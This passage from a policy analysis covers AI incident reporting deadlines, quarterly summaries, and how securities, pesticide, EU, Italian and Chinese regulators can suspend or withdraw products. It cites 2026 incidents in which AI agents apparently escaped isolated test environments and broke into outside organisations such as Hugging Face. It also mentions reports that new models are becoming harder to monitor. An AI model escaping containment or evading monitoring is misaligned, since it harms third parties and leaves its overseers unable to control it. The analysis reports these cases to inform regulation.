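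A deadline that runs from discovery also favours a developer that does not look very hard. A developer that checks its logs every day has to report sooner than one that checks them every six months. A report that gave the date of the event, the date of discovery and how the company found out would at least reveal slow detection. In OpenAI's case the gap between the two dates was about a week, and the victim noticed the attack first.

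Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face attack. Some of their questions are about how alarming the behaviour was, such as how hard the isolated environment was to escape and what the instructions had encouraged the models to do. Others are about OpenAI, including whether it had seen warning signs, how quickly it alerted the victim, and when it plans to resume testing and with what safeguards.

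Voluntary disclosure answered the first kind of question better than the second. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A company facing lawsuits has an understandable reason to set such limits, so a regulator needs some power to ask follow-up questions.

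A developer can't answer all of this in 72 hours, and its engineers should spend that time stopping the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the emergency is over. Existing laws in California and Illinois come close to this. They let a developer amend its first report but don't require it to, so a company can send one paragraph and nothing more. The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary demand additional information by regulation, which would make a second, fuller report possible.

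Developers should also report near misses, meaning harms that did not materialize, as Kolt and colleagues propose. Existing databases of AI incidents had largely ignored them. Near misses could go into the next periodic report, without a 72-hour deadline.

### Is every three months often enough?

New York requires developers to send DIGIT quarterly summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. An assessment finished on 1 January may therefore not reach DIGIT until 30 April, 119 days later, while one finished on 31 March has to arrive within 30 days. If assessments are spread evenly over the quarter and developers file at the deadline, the average delay is about 75 days. With yearly reports and the same 30-day deadline, the longest delay would be over a year.

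Quarterly reports are too slow for emergencies, but they could reveal an incident that a company had not thought worth announcing. On New York's schedule, a summary covering the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been due on 30 October, long after the public had read about it. A summary covering April to June would have been due on 30 July, the same day Anthropic disclosed breaches that dated back to April.

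A developer that must finish its risk assessment before a launch is under pressure to rush it. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other evaluation groups have argued that regular reporting avoids this pressure and saves time. The deadline stays the same even when a competitor is about to release something.

The obvious comparison is with company accounts, which listed companies in the United States have long reported to investors every quarter. In both cases, a series of reports shows a trend that a single report cannot. A confidential summary for a regulator is less likely to make managers think only about the next few months, which is the usual complaint about quarterly accounts. The summary does not move a share price, so managers have less reason to make the quarter look better than it was.

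The bigger difference is in what the reports measure. A dollar of revenue means the same thing in March and in June, but a capability test stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. The developer then has to replace it with a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. A developer could also begin using a new model in the second week of a quarter and replace it before the summary is due, so officials would read about a system the company no longer runs.

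Monthly reports would shorten the delay but triple the work, and in most months there would be little new to report. It would be better for the law to also require a short notice when a developer decides to use a model "extensively internally". SB 53 already requires a framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before making that decision, which is easy to identify and date. The quarterly summary would then cover how the model had behaved since.

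The burden also depends on how many offices require a summary. A large developer covered by all three states' laws will have to submit twelve quarterly summaries a year, and would have to submit sixteen if the FRONTIER bill passed and left the state duties in place. If the offices accepted the same document, the developer would need to write only four.

### The schedule each side would defend

Supporters of public reports and audits would probably keep most of the table and fill its gaps. Developers would report when they release a model and again when they learn something important about a model already in use. They would also send a quarterly summary covering a required minimum, report any break-in by their models within 72 hours, and have an auditor check all of it once a year. These supporters want evidence for future laws, so they have the most to gain from reports that officials can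 compare.

Supporters of making a developer's right to operate depend on a current filing have a reason to keep the filing short, since it should be easy to tell whether a document is complete if a company can lose access to its market over it. They could defend requiring a yearly statement of owners, contacts and finances, updated whenever these change, with a box confirming that the developer has sent its quarterly summaries. Judgments about risk would go in the summaries, where a dispute over wording would not make the company's operations unlawful.

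Opponents of mandatory reporting would drop scheduled reports. They might accept a single federal notice after an incident that caused serious harm, and leave the rest to company boards and voluntary exchanges between developers. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive any, a rule that would suit such an exchange. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies pool and anonymize their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. An exchange like this works best for near misses, which companies can discuss without naming a victim.

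Some of the evidence needed to choose between these schedules should be available soon. California's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027. If it shows no incidents in a year when AI systems from three companies broke into outside organizations, the current definition will be very hard to defend. The quarterly summaries are harder to judge from outside, but officials could say how often they had learned something new from one or acted on it. If they have done neither after two years, the summaries should have different contents or be discontinued. Developers could help their own case by recording how many hours each report takes, since the argument about cost has so far relied on estimates for AI laws in general.

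The voluntary approach depends on how quickly companies disclose incidents when no law requires it. OpenAI took one day to announce its part in an attack that the victim had already made public. It had not disclosed the hijacking of the German website when Reuters reported it about four months later.

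## How revocation and suspension work in securities and pesticide regulation

American regulators can already take a company's shares or products off the market if it fails to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this to companies that stop publishing their accounts, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can do it to pesticide makers that do not deliver safety studies. Since 2020, foreign companies have also faced a trading ban if American inspectors cannot check their auditors. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill apply a similar idea to AI developers, but neither is in force yet. Past use of the older laws shows how long such a sanction takes, whom it harms and whether companies respond.

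### How a company loses its securities registration

A company whose shares are registered with the SEC must file annual and quarterly reports. If it doesn't, section 12(j) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend the registration for up to twelve months or revoke it, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Brokers may not trade a security once the SEC has revoked its registration, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Section 12(j)*. The company can keep operating, but its shareholders lose most of their chances to sell.

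The leading decision on this power is the SEC's *In the Matter of Gateway International Holdings, Inc. and Lawrence A. Consalvi* (2006). Under the process it describes, a company that cannot file on time must first notify the SEC within one business day of the deadline, and then automatically gets 15 more calendar days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one.

If the company keeps missing deadlines, the SEC can open a proceeding with an order that lists the missing reports. The company has ten days to answer, according to BrokeAndBroker's *SEC ALJ Sent To Woodshed In Remanded Listing Revocation*, and if it doesn't, it can lose by default. A company that contests the case goes before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the agency, and can appeal to the SEC's commissioners and then to a federal court. Advanzeon Solutions, which took its case to court, admitted breaking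 its reporting duties but challenged the revocation, according to Hall Approved's *Advanzeon Solutions, Inc. v. SEC*.

Section 12(k) of the same act gives the SEC a faster and milder power: it can halt trading in a security for a matter of days without first holding a hearing, for example when it suspects price manipulation. The security stays registered, so the company must still file its reports.

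### The Gateway factors

Gateway was a California company that refurbished and sold used machine tools. It stopped filing reports in early 2003 because two subsidiaries refused to give access to their financial records, and it then missed two annual and five quarterly reports. In October 2003, SEC staff warned Gateway that they intended to recommend enforcement. Over the next year and a half, Gateway bought seven businesses, paying mostly with its own shares, while the latest accounts available to investors dated from 2002.

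Gateway hired new auditors in December 2004, after a financial consultant advised that up-to-date filings would make it easier to raise money. The SEC opened its case in April 2005. Gateway filed the overdue annual figures that June, but its auditor could not check part of them, so they did not meet the SEC's rules. It then filed several subsequent reports late.

The commissioners had never before ruled on a contested appeal about the right section 12(j) sanction for missing reports. They said they would consider, among other things:

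- how serious the violations were;
- whether they were isolated or repeated;
- how far the company was to blame;
- what it had done to repair the violations and prevent new ones;
- how believable its promises about the future were.

Gateway did badly on every count, and the commissioners revoked its registration on 31 May 2006, three years after the first missing report fell due and about thirteen months after the case began. Gateway's lawyer had suggested a suspension of several months instead, but the commissioners thought this too weak because Gateway had repeatedly promised to comply and fallen short. They also ordered its chief executive, Lawrence Consalvi, to cease and desist from causing further violations.

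Filing all overdue reports after a case has begun does not guarantee that a company will avoid revocation. In an earlier case, the SEC asked a judge to reconsider a revocation after e-Smart Technologies submitted its overdue audited reports, but it warned other companies not to expect the same treatment. If late filing always prevented revocation, a company could safely ignore its deadlines until the SEC acted.

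Gateway could have ended its reporting duty lawfully. A company with fewer than 300 shareholders of record can file a short form that suspends the duty immediately and ends its registration 90 days later. Gateway had about 74 such shareholders, and Consalvi said the company's lawyers had recommended going private, but Gateway never filed the form.

### Which companies the SEC removes, and who bears the loss

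The SEC filed 120 actions over delinquent filings in fiscal 2021, then 129, 121, 59 and 84 over the next four years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The average is about 103 a year. The number of companies that lose their registration may be quite different, because some cases end without revocation and a single order can name several companies, as many of the orders in the SEC's *Releases Related to Delinquent Filings* do.

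Few of the targets are as active as Gateway was. The SEC brought 26 cases in six days in August 2022, more than it had brought earlier that year. Securities Lawyer 101 found that some of the companies had already dissolved and sold their assets. Others had lost their registration before, re-registered by filing a Form 10, and then stopped reporting again.

The SEC has good reason to pursue dormant companies, because a fraudster can take one over by having himself appointed director, issue shares to himself and his friends, promote the stock, and sell at the inflated price. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Revokes Registration of 8 Issuers to Prevent Corporate Hijackings* describes revocation as a cheap and effective way to stop this. RKO Resources, a defaulted Nevada company based in Montreal, would have been a convenient target. It had filed nothing since its report for September 2012, yet eight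 dealers were still making a market in its shares in April 2015.

When trading stops, shareholders bear the loss. Outside investors owned about 29 percent of Gateway, worth roughly $470,000 to $9 million at the prices of its 2003 and 2004 fiscal years. Gateway argued that revocation would hurt these investors. The commissioners answered that they also had to protect people who might buy the shares later, so harm to existing shareholders could not decide the matter. Gateway's officers and directors owned the other 71 percent and therefore bore most of the loss. If a company's shares were widely held, the loss would fall mainly on investors who had no say in whether the company filed its reports.

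These cases are weak evidence of how a successful company would react, because a dormant shell has little to lose. The Gateway case is more informative. Consalvi ignored the staff's warning and acted only when he saw that registration could help him raise money. The law judge found that he brought the reports up to date "because of the possible revocation of its valuable registration status". The threat had some effect once he valued the registration, but even then Gateway never fully complied.

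### A trading ban for companies with uninspected auditors

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act addresses companies that file reports on time but whose audits American regulators cannot inspect. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years it could not properly inspect auditors in China, so American investors relied on audits that no American official had reviewed. Both houses of Congress passed the act unanimously, according to Davis Polk, and it became law on 18 December 2020.

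The PCAOB first determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms. The SEC approved a framework for these determinations in November 2021, according to Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022). Each year, the SEC then identifies the companies that use the affected firms. These companies must make extra disclosures, including the name of any Chinese Communist Party official on their boards, according to KPMG.

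A company that the SEC identifies for enough years in a row loses access to American investors. The trading ban covers over-the-counter markets as well as exchanges, so the company cannot escape it by moving to a less regulated market. According to Winston & Strawn, the company can avoid the ban by certifying that it will use an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect.

The original act allowed three years before a ban. Congress cut this to two in December 2022 and clarified that obstruction by any foreign authority could trigger the process, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. The change moved the earliest possible bans from 2024 to 2023.

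The PCAOB did not have to wait that long for China. It signed an agreement on inspections with the Chinese authorities in August 2022 and later issued a new determination on auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Vedder Price.

### Did the threat open the audit files?

The timing suggests that the threat helped. China had resisted inspections for years and agreed to them twenty months after the act became law, while its companies still had time to avoid a ban. The threat was also unusually definite, because the SEC had to prohibit trading once the PCAOB had made its determination and the required years had passed. China could not hope that a friendly official would choose not to enforce the ban.

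The shorter deadline deserves less credit, because Congress enacted it four months after the agreement. But the Senate had passed a two-year deadline in June 2021, so Chinese officials knew they might have less time.

But a sequence of events in one country cannot prove the cause. China may have wanted better relations with American investors for its own economic reasons, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the act. The threat probably contributed, but by an unknown amount.

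The act is also unusual in punishing companies for a decision their government made. A Chinese company could change its auditor or lobby officials in Beijing, but it could not authorise an inspection itself. If the pressure worked, it was probably because China cared about what its companies stood to lose. A developer that misses a filing in New York can fix the problem itself, so the same pressure should work faster there, as long as the developer values the market.

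### Demanding data about a pesticide

A pesticide registration is a licence that a company gets only if it shows that its product will not generally cause unreasonable harm, taking account of the costs and benefits of using it. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) notes that the company bears the burden of showing this for as long as the product is registered.

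EPA can issue a data call-in, which orders a company to submit specific new studies of a pesticide that is already on sale. If the studies do not arrive or are inadequate, EPA can issue a notice of intent to suspend the pesticide's registration. According to EPA, the suspension takes effect 30 days later unless the company shows that it has complied or someone harmed by the notice requests a hearing.

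EPA does not often use this power. Its *Notice of Intent To Suspend Certain Pesticide Registrations* (2012) concerned one copper product, its 2013 notice covered two cases, and its 2014 notice covered four.

### Eleven years of DCPA

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. By 1999, EPA had signs that it affected the thyroid in rats. A fetus needs thyroid hormones for its brain to develop, so the agency wanted a study of both mothers and their young. AMVAC Chemical Corporation, the only manufacturer, took more than nine years to provide one.

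| Date | Event | Time since the first demand in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | EPA demands more than 20 studies | None |
| January 2016 | The thyroid study falls due | About 3 years |
| April 2022 | EPA issues a notice of intent to suspend | About 9 years |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study | Over 9 years |
| May 2023 | EPA publishes its assessment of the risks to people | About 10 years |
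| 22 August 2023 | EPA suspends the registration over other missing data | About 10 years |
| November 2023 | EPA lifts the suspension | Over 10 years |
| 6 August 2024 | EPA issues an emergency order against all DCPA products | About 11 years |
| 23 October 2024 | EPA cancels the remaining registrations | Over 11 years |

The delay mattered because the study found changes in thyroid hormones in fetal rats whose mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no adverse thyroid effects even at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that some people who handled the product were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. A pregnant worker could therefore have had no symptoms while receiving more than twice the dose that affected the fetal rats.

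The threat of suspension produced results, though AMVAC was already making slow progress. It had submitted a preliminary report for the thyroid study in May 2021, eleven months before EPA's notice, and it submitted the full study four months after the notice. AMVAC requested a hearing, which extended the process from 30 days to sixteen months. Once the suspension took effect, AMVAC supplied enough of the remaining data within about three months for EPA to lift it. EPA (2024) described the notice as "very rarely used", and the obvious criticism is that the agency could have sent one in 2016.

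The 2023 suspension applied only to the concentrated ingredient from which AMVAC made the products that growers bought. EPA imposed it because of missing paperwork, not safety, and lifted it after AMVAC supplied the paperwork. By then, the agency had already published its finding that DCPA could harm unborn children.

EPA spent the following months discussing safeguards with AMVAC, which offered to limit how much each worker handled and to keep spraying away from homes. In April 2024 the company said it had voluntarily stopped selling DCPA until EPA approved new labels. EPA did not think this was enough, because growers could still lawfully spray the stocks they had and the agency could not enforce AMVAC's promise.

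An ordinary cancellation can take several years if the company contests it, so EPA used its emergency power, which it can use if a product poses an imminent hazard and the danger is too urgent to allow a hearing first. The order took effect at once and banned the use of DCPA as well as its sale. AMVAC could still request a hearing afterwards on whether the hazard was imminent. Mondaq reports that EPA had not issued such an order in almost 40 years.

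Within two weeks, on 19 August, AMVAC wrote that it would cancel its remaining American registrations, according to EPA (2024). It told TurfNet that it continued "to question EPA's conclusions" but thought cancellation was the best course.

Some of the cost fell on growers. EPA expected significant extra costs for growers of bok choy, collards and kale, who have few alternative weedkillers. It also found that DCPA had high benefits for green onions and leeks in California. These crops trade internationally, so growers probably could not recover the cost by raising prices. AMVAC refunded customers for unopened stock, and EPA lets end users claim compensation, less any refund already received.

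### The regimes side by side

| | Securities revocation | Foreign audit law | Pesticide data suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Missed or deficient reports, or another breach of the act | A foreign authority blocks inspection of the auditor for two years in a row | Studies that EPA demanded are missing or inadequate |
| Decision-maker | SEC | PCAOB makes the determination; SEC identifies the companies and bans trading | EPA |
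| Hearing | Available before the sanction | The ban follows from the count of years | Available before the sanction, on request |
| Time to effect | About 13 months from the start of the Gateway case | Two years | 30 days if nobody objects; 16 months for DCPA |
| Who is harmed | Shareholders | Shareholders | The manufacturer, and growers if supplies run short |
| Way back | Register again with a Form 10 | Use an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect | Submit the missing data |
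| Record of use | 59 to 129 actions a year, fiscal 2021 to 2025 | China agreed to inspections before any ban could start | Rare, with one to four notices announced at a time in 2012 to 2014 |

The SEC uses its power to suspend and revoke more often than EPA does, mostly against companies that barely operate. In one EPA case, the company was active and its customers depended on the product, and EPA waited nine years before threatening to suspend. This fits the idea that officials act more readily when little is at stake, but some of the difference could be because pesticide studies are harder to produce and judge than financial accounts.

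### What an AI law could copy

EPA's power to name the study it wants is the most useful one to borrow, because the states' quarterly summaries cover only assessments that a developer chose to make. With a similar power, New York's DIGIT could order a developer to test whether an internal model can break out of its test environment and to report the results by a set date. If the developer sent nothing, DIGIT could start a suspension without proving that the model was dangerous.

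EPA estimated that 385 respondents would spend about $241 million and 2.55 million hours on its data call-ins, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks Renewal for Ongoing Pesticide Data Collection Duties*. That averages about $625,000 and 6,600 hours per respondent. A developer with $500 million in revenue could afford that, though a test of an AI model may cost much more or much less than a study of a chemical. A law could cap the number of tests an office may demand each year, which would limit the cost and stop officials from using tests to harass a company.

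EPA's 30-day deadline is also worth copying. A developer would get a notice listing the missing documents, and its registration would lapse after 30 days unless it filed them or asked for a hearing. The government would not have to sue first, and a company that had forgotten to file could fix the problem in an afternoon. A developer could still ask for a hearing to gain time, as AMVAC did, so the hearing would need its own deadline. Two weeks ought to be enough for a hearing about a missing list of owners.

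The DCPA case shows the weakness of a countdown that starts only when an agency chooses to send a notice. The foreign audit law avoids this by requiring the SEC to identify companies every year and ban trading once they reach the limit. An AI law could require the regulator to send a notice within 30 days of any missed deadline. It could also follow the audit law in penalizing a lack of access. A developer that prevented its outside assessor from examining its models twice in a row could lose the right to release new ones. Two years would be too long to wait, since a developer might replace its models several times in that period. With assessments every six months, the second failure could come after one year.

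Gateway's five factors would help officials choose between suspension and revocation. A developer that files a week late for the first time should not get the same treatment as one that has ignored requests for a year. A short automatic extension like the one in securities law would give New York's disclosure statement the grace period it lacks.

Regulators need separate powers to deal with missing reports and dangerous products. Pesticide law provides both, and the FRONTIER bill would too. Without a separate power to act on danger, a regulator that receives an overdue safety test with alarming results has two bad options. It can restore the registration, as EPA did for DCPA in 2023, or pretend that the paperwork is still incomplete.

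Under securities law, the duty to file annual and quarterly reports comes with registration, so it ends when the SEC revokes a company's registration. This is tolerable for a dormant shell company whose shares nobody can trade any more. But an AI developer that lost its registration might keep training models and using them internally, and officials would want to hear from it more than before. An AI law should therefore require developers to keep reporting incidents and internal risks for as long as they have a frontier model.

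A law could also reduce the harm to customers. It could start by banning the developer from taking new customers, an approach suggested by the SEC's concern for future investors. This would hurt a growing developer but leave existing users with a working product. If the developer still did not file, a full suspension could follow once customers had had time to move their data and find another supplier. The law could also require the developer to refund unused subscriptions, much as AMVAC paid for unopened containers.

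### Chokepoints that AI services may lack

The SEC can stop trading in a delinquent company's shares without the company's cooperation. It publishes an order, and brokers have to obey because they depend on the SEC for their right to do business. This works even against a foreign company with no staff or money, such as RKO Resources. DCPA was also easy for EPA to restrict because it was a physical product that came from a single manufacturer and reached growers through distributors and retailers.

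A developer can sell access to a model over the internet from its own servers, without a broker. An order that binds only the developer, as New York's ban does, therefore works only if the developer obeys it or a court forces it to.

Cloud companies resell models to businesses, app stores distribute chatbots, and payment companies collect the subscriptions, so they could partly substitute for brokers. A law could forbid them to deal in an unregistered developer's models, as section 12(j) forbids brokers to trade a revoked stock. They would need a public list that was always up to date, and protection from lawsuits by developers they cut off. Cloud companies are the most promising because they are few, large and already careful about whom they supply. But some of them also develop frontier models, and would probably be slow to cut off their own.

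The effect on the company would also be much greater than in securities law. Gateway could keep selling machine tools after its shares lost their registration. A developer that cannot offer its models may have no other business, so officials would have to be willing to do far more damage over a missed filing than the SEC usually does.

None of these intermediaries can stop a developer from using a model internally. If the developer rents its computers, the data centre's owner could in principle switch them off, but several of the largest developers own data centres. A regulator would need inspectors or a court order to enforce a ban on internal use, whereas the SEC can rely on brokers to enforce its orders.

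Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest case for suspension. EPA could prohibit growers from using DCPA, and AMVAC could take back the limited number of unopened containers. A downloaded model does not run out, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. A suspension could stop the developer from releasing its next model and require websites to remove the current one, but it could not recover the copies people already had.

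## How the EU, Italy and China can keep an AI model off the market

Italy stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from offering its chatbot in 2025. China has also stopped companies from offering AI services, and it requires providers to register a public chatbot before they launch it. The European Union gained the power to remove a model from the market on 2 August 2026, but so far it has only sent questions.

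### From an unanswered question to withdrawal in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, keep a provider's general-purpose model off the market. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Officials usually start by requesting information. The European Commission's *Article 91* reproduces the part of the Act that lets them ask for the documents a provider has to keep and anything else they need to judge whether it complies. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider or its representative has to reply. The provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

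If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), even if the provider has answered every question.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A company that ignores a questionnaire may therefore have to reveal far more than it would have by answering. California's officials have no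 comparable power under SB 53.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the provider to take steps to comply with certain duties, to take steps to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this makes it easier to ask for a withdrawal than for risk reduction, but a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

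Under Article 93, these demands are "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the Act, for ignoring a request for information or answering it badly, and for refusing access to a model. For any of these fines, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

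None of these four articles lets the Commission itself block a model if the provider pays the fine and keeps selling. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as a company refused to comply, but only where it explains how to set the amount. The paragraph that creates the penalties refers only to fines, so a provider could dispute whether the Commission may charge it by the day.

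### Can a missing report alone lead to withdrawal?

The wording of Article 93 leaves this open. The Commission could argue that withdrawal is necessary when the provider's silence makes the model's risks impossible to assess. The provider would answer that the Commission could have fined it for the silence or evaluated the model, so withdrawal was not yet necessary. The provider's argument seems stronger unless the provider has also refused an evaluation.

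The clause on complying with duties also omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. It covers only Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and representatives. To get an overdue incident report, the Commission would have to send a request for information and threaten a fine.

The implementing regulation adds a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding, before a full investigation, that the provider is likely to have broken the Act. Failing to file a required report could count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the risk.

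A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself this power without authority from the legislators. The AI Act requires the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, but the two articles that require this don't mention interim measures. The regulation also sets no limit on how long an interim ban may last, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER bill would expire after 45 days.

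### What the provider can do about it

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the Commission's file, but some confidential documents are open only to its outside lawyers and experts. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each new request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

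These rules apply to fines. For a withdrawal, Article 93 mentions only a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may choose to start. The provider would still have the general right under EU law to put its case, and it could sue. But it has more detailed procedural protection against a fine than against a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal would usually cost it more.

A provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. Article 93 does not set out how a provider can put a withdrawn model back on sale.

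### Four months of questions

The European Commission's guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office had held such talks for a year before its formal powers began.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of the informal talks, and was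 prompted by their failure to publish the required summary of their training data.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 91 requires model providers to supply what the Commission asks for, and it does not distinguish simple requests from formal ones. A provider that did not respond because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

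None of the leading developers tried it. By November the Commission had received answers from all of them, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission had already begun to talk about stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

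In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this inquiry as the Act's first test. On 6 November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

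Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That would complicate a fine for incomplete answers, since a company can't deliberately hide an incident it doesn't know about. The Commission could still argue that failing to watch the agents was negligent.

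On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So more than four months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had not opened a formal case. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission takes every step if necessary, including removal from the market.

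The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that it does apply once a model escapes testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

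Even if the Commission is right, withdrawal may not be a suitable remedy. Nobody can withdraw or recall a model that has never been on sale, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Commission could try to block that model's release with an interim order. To restrict the models OpenAI already sells, it would need evidence that they have the same fault or that the company's safeguards are inadequate for them too.

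### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy acted much faster in 2023, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is not specific to AI. The GDPR lets national authorities limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting it to train models, and did not check users' ages.

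OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, although the order did not require it to withdraw a product. On 11 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI explained more about its training data, gave Europeans a way to object to its use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

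In December 2024, more than twenty months after the suspension order, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because the company had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The suspension had produced changes within a month, but it also shows the danger of acting first, because OpenAI lost four weeks of business in Italy before any court had examined the Garante's reasoning. The annulment does not establish that the suspension was unlawful, since the court was ruling on the fine.

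The Garante used the same GDPR power against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, again with immediate effect. It had asked the companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies' answer included a claim that EU law did not apply to them, and the Garante found it wholly inadequate. This is the closest European example of a bad answer leading directly to exclusion, but the legal ground was the protection of Italian users' data. The poor answer made it harder for the companies to show that they were protecting that data.

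### China's filing

China requires providers to go to the regulator before launching a service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, Article 17 requires the provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

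The algorithm filing identifies the provider, the kind of service, its field of use and the type of algorithm, and includes the provider's own assessment of the algorithm. For the more demanding security assessment, providers describe where their training data came from and how they labelled it, and test whether the model produces forbidden content or refuses questions it should answer.

In practice a provider needs approval, though the process is formally a filing. Officials test the model themselves and can send the application back, and the CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. Apps built on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure and must display the model's name and filing number, so an app store or customer can check them.

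If a provider launches without filing, officials can warn it and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service under Article 21. If the service is based abroad, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and products that had skipped the filing were among its first targets.

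The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, but New York's filing condition covers such models too.

### Silence and what an investigation finds

| | EU AI Act | Italy, under the GDPR | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Rules for general-purpose models | Protection of personal data | Rules for public generative AI services |
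| Who must show what | The Commission must find a breach; an apparent one is enough for an interim ban | The Garante must identify an apparent breach; the company must be able to show that it complies | The provider must satisfy officials before launch |
| Speed | No formal case in the first four months; an interim ban could be quick | Immediate | The service waits for approval |
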